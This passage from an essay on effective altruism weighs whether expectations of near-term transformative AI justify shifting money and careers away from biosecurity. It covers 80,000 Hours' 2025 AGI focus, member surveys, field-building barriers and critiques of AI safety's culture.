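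Pandemic defences might also make it safer to delay AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* guesses that superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research would reduce that chance by about one percentage point. Engineered pandemics, at 0.033% a year, would add only a thirtieth as much risk as each year of research removes. If these very uncertain guesses are right, delay is already worthwhile, and reducing the biological risk by a tenth barely strengthens the case for it. Biosecurity would matter more to the decision to delay if safety research were slower or pandemics were much more likely.

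#### Uncertainty about the date

A donor can weigh several possible arrival dates for transformative AI instead of planning for one. Suppose a donor gives it a 50% chance of arriving in year 10, a 30% chance of arriving in year 30, and a 20% chance of not arriving this century. The programme in the model would then have 5, 25 or 95 useful years, with a probability-weighted average of 29. Its expected benefit would fall by a factor of 3.3, rather than the factor of 19 that applies if AI is certain to arrive in year 10, even with no increase in biological risk. About two thirds of the remaining benefit comes from the 20% chance that AI does not arrive this century, so a donor who mostly expects early AI can still have good reason to fund slow biosecurity projects.

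An early transition would also limit what AI safety funding could achieve. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* predicts that AI safety would then be fairly well funded, partly through investments in AI companies, but probably unable to spend most of its resources effectively before AI automates AI research. An extra dollar for AI safety may therefore be least useful in the same futures where a dollar for biosecurity has the least time to have an effect.

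### Did the argument change anyone's plans?

Many people have made the argument, but it is hard to find anyone who moved money out of biosecurity because of it. At an effective altruism conference in the San Francisco Bay Area, people working outside AI often cited it when they doubted the value of their projects. Some potential funders have also been sceptical about investing in causes other than AI. These reports are anecdotal, do not name the funders and do not single out biosecurity.

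By 2025 the argument was common enough to attract public replies. In May, a commenter on *AI can solve all EA problems, so why keep focusing on them?* wrote that many effective altruists basically agreed, citing MacAskill's and 80,000 Hours' decisions to concentrate on artificial general intelligence. But both could have done so because they thought AI mattered more, even if they didn't think it made other work useless. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill proposed working on a wider range of problems connected to the transition, including several outside traditional AI safety. His proposal fits the second premise of the undercutting argument but not the third.

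The discussion has often been about causes other than biosecurity. *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* asks whether global health and animal welfare projects are "robust" to a future transformed by AI. Such projects can take decades to produce benefits, whereas a stockpile of masks is useful as soon as people can reach it.

One longtermist who argued that nothing is neutral towards AI had moved their career towards it after thinking about advanced AI for at least a year. But they thought the main disagreement was over how dangerous biology was, so their move is better evidence that AI outweighed biosecurity than that AI undercut the value of biosecurity work.

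Snyder-Beattie expects superintelligence soon but still works on biosecurity. He told 80,000 Hours that he chose the field while working at an institute in Oxford where everyone else was focused on AI. By his count, fewer than 100 people were working full-time on strategies that covered the worst cases. He thought biosecurity was neglected and tractable enough to make up for posing a smaller risk than AI. Cotra, whose timelines are similar to his, reasoned in much the same way when she advised some people to leave AI for biosecurity.

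Short timelines may have changed which biosecurity projects he prefers. When asked whether AI was the reason for his two-and-a-half-year schedule for the main defence plan, he answered "possibly" and said he also thought the plan was achievable in that time. He considered even a 10% chance that AI would speed up the development of biological weapons a reason to sprint. Short timelines can therefore shift work towards quick projects within biosecurity without reducing the field's budget.

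Coefficient Giving's spending also suggests that its staff do not believe AI will soon make pandemic defences worthless. Its biosecurity funding has grown even though they now expect transformative AI sooner.

The evidence for the years before 2025 is less clear, because biosecurity funding stayed level then. A private belief in the undercutting argument could have contributed to that. But the budget did not change in 2022, when Cotra moved her AI forecast to an earlier date.

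Clatterbuck has suggested how other existential risks could lose funding even if nobody thought AI made work on them less valuable. If a funder puts them in the same category as AI and keeps the category's total fixed, any increase for AI has to come from the others. This explanation fits Open Philanthropy poorly, because its total giving was growing.

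## Careers, social networks and the turn to AI

Longtermists may also have turned to AI for reasons that have little to do with the arguments for prioritising it. Many of them trained in technical subjects, know people at AI companies and can apply for well-paid jobs in AI safety. They also get career advice from a few organisations that put AI first. On this explanation, the movement would have shifted towards AI even if the case for biosecurity had been equally good.

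### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

80,000 Hours is the effective altruism movement's main career adviser. In the 2024 EA Survey, 58% of white respondents and 65% of other respondents selected it when asked how they had become involved in the movement. In March 2025, it announced that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn as wide a range of tasks as people can (Bowerman, 2025).

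The version on 80,000 Hours' website, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, gives the reasons. The organisation thought AI companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It saw a chance to influence the technology before laws and norms became fixed, and thought fairly little work had gone into reducing the dangers. It also had too few researchers and writers to cover AI safety well while writing about everything else.

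80,000 Hours had ranked AI first since 2016, so the announcement did not change its top priority. Many of its staff already agreed with the ranking. The practical changes varied by service. The 80% figure in the table comes from *80 000 hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, a critical post on the EA Forum.

| Service | Treatment of subjects unrelated to AI |
|---|---|
| Articles | Old ones stay online but may be less prominent; new ones are unlikely |
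| Podcast | Used to cover many subjects; about 80% of new episodes and other material to be about AGI |
| Job board | Still lists these jobs, but is more selective |
| One-to-one advice | Advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI |

80,000 Hours still planned to give advice on biosecurity where it overlaps with AI. It cited its recent material on mirror bacteria as an example of the harder cases it would have to judge. It accepted that the fields it was leaving would become more neglected, and suggested that someone else start an organisation to advise on biosecurity careers.

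Biosecurity has stayed near the top of 80,000 Hours' ranking of the world's problems. In June 2025, the organization added AI-enabled power grabs near the top, according to its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025). Engineered pandemics rank third, behind power-seeking AI systems and extreme concentration of power, both in a copy of the list in Small Wars Journal (2026) and in the current list on 80,000 Hours' website.

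80,000 Hours no longer investigates problems unrelated to advanced AI, and it warns that its views on them will probably become outdated. It also concentrates on the top-ranked problems, because a small team learns more by specialising. Engineered pandemics can therefore rank close to the two AI problems and still get much less new advice.

The 80,000 Hours announcement came too late to cause the funding gap, which existed by 2024, and biosecurity funding more than doubled in the year of the announcement. Any effect is more likely to appear among people choosing careers from 2025 onwards. The advisers' earlier preference for AI could have had an effect sooner. It is consistent with the movement's workforce in 2019, when over four times as many people already worked on AI as on biosecurity.

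Some critics objected more to how 80,000 Hours had made the decision than to the decision itself. The newcomer who wrote the critical post thought the change might be justified, but disliked the lack of transparency and consultation. Another commenter warned that it could damage 80,000 Hours' credibility for years if AI progress stalled. A third critic complained that 80,000 Hours was treating the comparison of causes as finished. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours replied that people and organisations trying to do good have always had to aim at some intermediate goal. That is true, but an adviser that studies only one such goal is less likely to notice when another becomes more promising. 80,000 Hours called its strategy a bet and said it would look for signs of failure.

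### Members and employers

Rethink Priorities received 2,166 valid responses to its 2020 survey. Of the respondents, 71% were men and 82% were 34 or younger, and their median age on joining the movement was 24. More seemed to be building skills and credentials than trying to have an immediate impact. Many members therefore learn the movement's priorities before they have settled into a profession, when they can easily follow its advice.

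In *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, 68% of respondents had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 61% had attended one of the world's top 15 universities. The 68% figure fits the picture of a technically educated movement, but it includes biologists as well as programmers, so it doesn't show a bias towards computing. Oxford was popular for graduate study, probably because the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute were there. Both institutes did philosophical work, so Oxford's popularity is some evidence that philosophy also shaped the membership.

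The members' backgrounds changed too little to explain a change in priorities by themselves. The 2020 respondents resembled those of 2019, when AI and biosecurity received equal funding. By 2024 the membership was somewhat older and included fewer students, but most other results were similar. Members' technical training could still have mattered more after 2020, as AI safety began to offer more jobs that used it.

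Personal ties to AI companies are easier to document. Karnofsky, who made AI a major priority at Open Philanthropy in 2016, now works at Anthropic. He is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, according to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Her brother Dario, the chief executive, was one of the three researchers whose advice Karnofsky relied on in 2016, though Dario now distances himself from effective altruism. AFP adds that the movement has influenced staff, especially those working on safety, at OpenAI and other AI companies. No biosecurity employer has both comparable wealth and such close ties to the movement.

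Status attracts people to jobs, as does pay. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill describes technical AI safety jobs at some employers as exciting and prestigious, with clever colleagues. He contrasts them with public campaigning, which pays much less and attracts more hostility. These incentives therefore favour certain technical jobs more than AI risk work as a whole.

MacAskill also reports that AI safety groups often displace effective altruism groups at universities. A student who would once have joined a general group and heard about several causes may now join one whose organisers have already chosen AI, so biosecurity loses a chance to recruit that student even if nobody has argued against it.

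AI safety can now grow even when effective altruism does not. Effective altruism grew steadily until 2022 and then had several difficult years after FTX failed, but the number of people in AI safety more than doubled between 2022 and 2025. If AI's rise had depended mainly on the movement's networks, it should have slowed when the movement did.

### Engagement, longtermism and deference

In the 2024 EA Survey, high engagement with the movement was the strongest predictor of how respondents rated causes. Rethink Priorities also asked respondents whether they agreed with particular ideas, and the table shows how their answers related to their ratings of AI and biosecurity.

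| Respondents who... | Rating of AI | Rating of biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| were highly engaged with the movement | higher | similar |
| thought effects on the very long-term future matter most | higher | no strong relationship |
| accepted long shots, or a high risk of having no impact | higher | no strong relationship |
| expected digital minds to have most of the future's value | higher | no strong relationship |
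| wanted the movement to defer to mainstream experts | lower | no strong relationship |

This fits the 2019 survey, in which AI's supporters were more likely than biosecurity's to favour longtermist causes. Biosecurity's appeal to people with different outlooks may also explain why many members rated it a near-top priority but few put it first.

Social pressure could produce the link between engagement and prioritizing AI, if members come to share the views of the people they spend time with. People who already worry about AI may also become more engaged because the movement gives them something to do about it. Engaged members have also probably read more of the arguments. A survey that asks everyone only once cannot distinguish between these explanations.

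Belief in longtermism explains less of AI's recent rise than the table might suggest. Average agreement with longtermism fell by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale between 2022 and 2024, while AI's rating rose. Some members probably worry about AI because they think it could kill people alive today. 80,000 Hours thinks that someone who ignored future generations but expected AGI as soon as 2030 would plausibly still rank AI and biological risks highest.

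The question about mainstream experts does not measure deference to the movement's own senior figures. Members who distrust outside experts may still trust leading longtermists, who favoured AI before most members did. Deference to them could therefore have helped move the wider membership towards AI.

Deference can also make a shared opinion look like several independent ones. 80,000 Hours says its ranking draws mainly on people who work on effective altruism, AI and existential risk, and names Coefficient Giving and the research group Forethought as examples. MacAskill, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, also established Forethought. The fact that all three organisations take AI very seriously is therefore weaker evidence than three separate investigations would be. MacAskill says very few people are now trying to work out which new causes deserve attention, so a mistake in the shared view could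 last for years.

### Courses, fellowships and first jobs

Beginners can get into AI safety more easily than biosecurity, as a young person who had looked for biosecurity work described on the EA Forum. Within a year, an undergraduate interested in AI safety can study the subject alone, complete a fellowship and start work at a non-profit. Biosecurity has introductory courses and research programmes of eight to 12 weeks, but few obvious next steps. The Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity fellowship requires a graduate degree, doctoral study or at least three years of relevant experience. The Fellowship for Ending Bioweapons requires a graduate degree or enrolment in a doctoral programme.

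Many biosecurity organisations are small and have little time to train people, so a microbiologist or a former congressional aide can be useful to them sooner than a new graduate. One forum writer complained that advisers told young people not to bother with another degree, although many of the people who got the jobs had one.

The 80,000 Hours job board suggests a lower barrier. A staff member's breakdown of the biosecurity jobs it listed in 2025 adds up to 287. About half were open to people with less than five years' experience, though only 44 (15%) were entry-level. Someone replied that employers may hire people with more experience than their advertisements require, because so many apply. The breakdown does not cover AI jobs, so it cannot be used to compare the two fields.

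These barriers seem to conflict with the advice that generalists should consider leaving AI for biosecurity. 80,000 Hours also says that people don't need to be biologists and that the field most needs engineers and people who can build organisations. The barriers and the advice can be consistent if biosecurity needs generalists who have already run projects. Someone who has managed an AI safety group for five years may be able to switch easily, while a student with no experience in either field will usually find AI easier to enter.

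#### ChatGPT or the organisers

Another participant in the forum discussion thought that biosecurity had recruited and trained people badly, partly because of poor decisions, and had begun to do much better only in the previous few months. They called a new fellowship on AI and biology roughly the first of its kind. By contrast, they thought AI safety had recruited extremely well for about four years, mostly because its organisers had worked hard, and they doubted that ChatGPT had made the growth inevitable. The original writer agreed that the organisers had done well, but also credited funders and wondered how much of the approach would work in biosecurity.

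COVID-19 drew enormous public attention to biological danger, as ChatGPT later did to AI, but the number of people working on existential biological risks remained small. Attention alone was evidently not enough to expand a field, and AI safety's courses and fellowships may have made the difference by giving interested people a way in. The comparison is rough, because much of the interest in pandemics was in ordinary outbreaks, which people could work on in public health without any contact with longtermists. AI companies were also creating and funding safety jobs themselves.

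If the organisers were responsible for much of the growth, some of AI's lead after 2020 came from the movement's earlier choices. People who had already decided that AI mattered most built the courses, and some graduates could then teach or hire the next group. Small differences in growth compound, so if two fields start at the same size, and one grows by 21% a year (as technical AI safety did) and the other by 10%, the first will be about 60% larger after five years.

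Some people who enter AI safety this way don't share the movement's reasons. One critic had met people who finished an introductory course apparently unaware that anyone feared an existential catastrophe. AI safety's growing workforce is therefore weaker evidence of a change in longtermists' priorities than it appears.

### Criticism of AI safety's culture

Ahmed and colleagues' *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) examines how the field produces and spreads its ideas. It describes a community whose members learn about AI risk through web forums and career advice, make forecasts, publish research and enter prize competitions, with each activity helping to sustain the others. A student might join a campus group, read the forums, take a job at an AI company and then use research from those forums at work. Ahmed and colleagues also think that grants from FTX's Future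 Fund helped the community influence how outsiders think about AI.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes standards for the field, draws on this work to warn that members of the community could come to think alike without noticing. This could happen because the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and a small group has a large influence on policy. The paper recommends publishing more of the evidence in a form that outsiders can check.

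This criticism better explains how a community can maintain a belief than why the belief is about AI. Longtermists in biosecurity use the same forum and have used the same career adviser, and some complain of groupthink too. Ahmed and colleagues did not set out to compare the AI safety community with others in depth, so their study cannot show whether AI safety's culture is unusually closed.

Researchers' training seems to affect what they study. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of how the field has treated harm to Black communities, classifies 2,182 AI safety papers published between 2020 and 2025. About 97% appeared at venues for machine learning or language processing. Just over a third were about the internal workings of models, and only about 1% were about people. The catastrophic risks that people in the field talk about in public were almost absent.

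Many researchers may choose problems that suit their skills and will get a paper accepted, whatever they believe about extinction. But a paper can help people control a dangerous system without mentioning danger, and much of the discussion of existential risk takes place outside these venues. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual system outside universities, which freed them from academic baggage but may also have deprived them of some of academia's strengths.

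The main reply to the critics is that people outside the movement reached similar conclusions. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people. Hundreds of AI scientists signed the 2023 statement on extinction, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whom 80,000 Hours describes as the two most-cited AI researchers of all time. Both had made their reputations in mainstream AI research and did not need longtermists' approval.

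The statement is good evidence that people can worry about AI without belonging to the movement, but it put AI alongside pandemics, not above them. People who agree that AI is dangerous can also disagree about when AGI will arrive, and most of the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected it much later than 2030.

Some people changed their minds despite having little professional reason to. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher, told AFP that he had found it "a little bit off-putting" when AI became a major cause in effective altruism, but that he had been "totally wrong". AFP interviewed him at one of the movement's conferences, where it would not have met people who remained unconvinced and left.

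### Social causes and true beliefs

A belief can be true even if people hold it for social reasons. A student who works on AI because all their friends do may still be working on the greater risk. Rejecting a belief merely because of its origin is known as the genetic fallacy. But social causes affect how much an outsider can learn from a group's agreement.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that the next dollar would do more good in AI than in biosecurity. If AI is the better use, there is a 90% chance that longtermists will favour it. If it isn't, there is still a 70% chance that they will favour it, because of their training, friends and job prospects. Hearing that they favour AI should then raise the outsider's estimate from 50% to only 56%. If social influences were weaker, and the chance of a mistaken consensus were 20% instead of 70%, the estimate should rise to 82%.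 The consensus is evidence for AI in both cases.

An outsider could learn more from people whose work gives them a reason to argue the opposite of what they say. Snyder-Beattie works on biosecurity but considers AI the larger risk, and Cotra, who spent years working on AI, advised some people to leave the field. They belong to the same movement and their views are not independent, but loyalty to their own fields does not easily explain those views.
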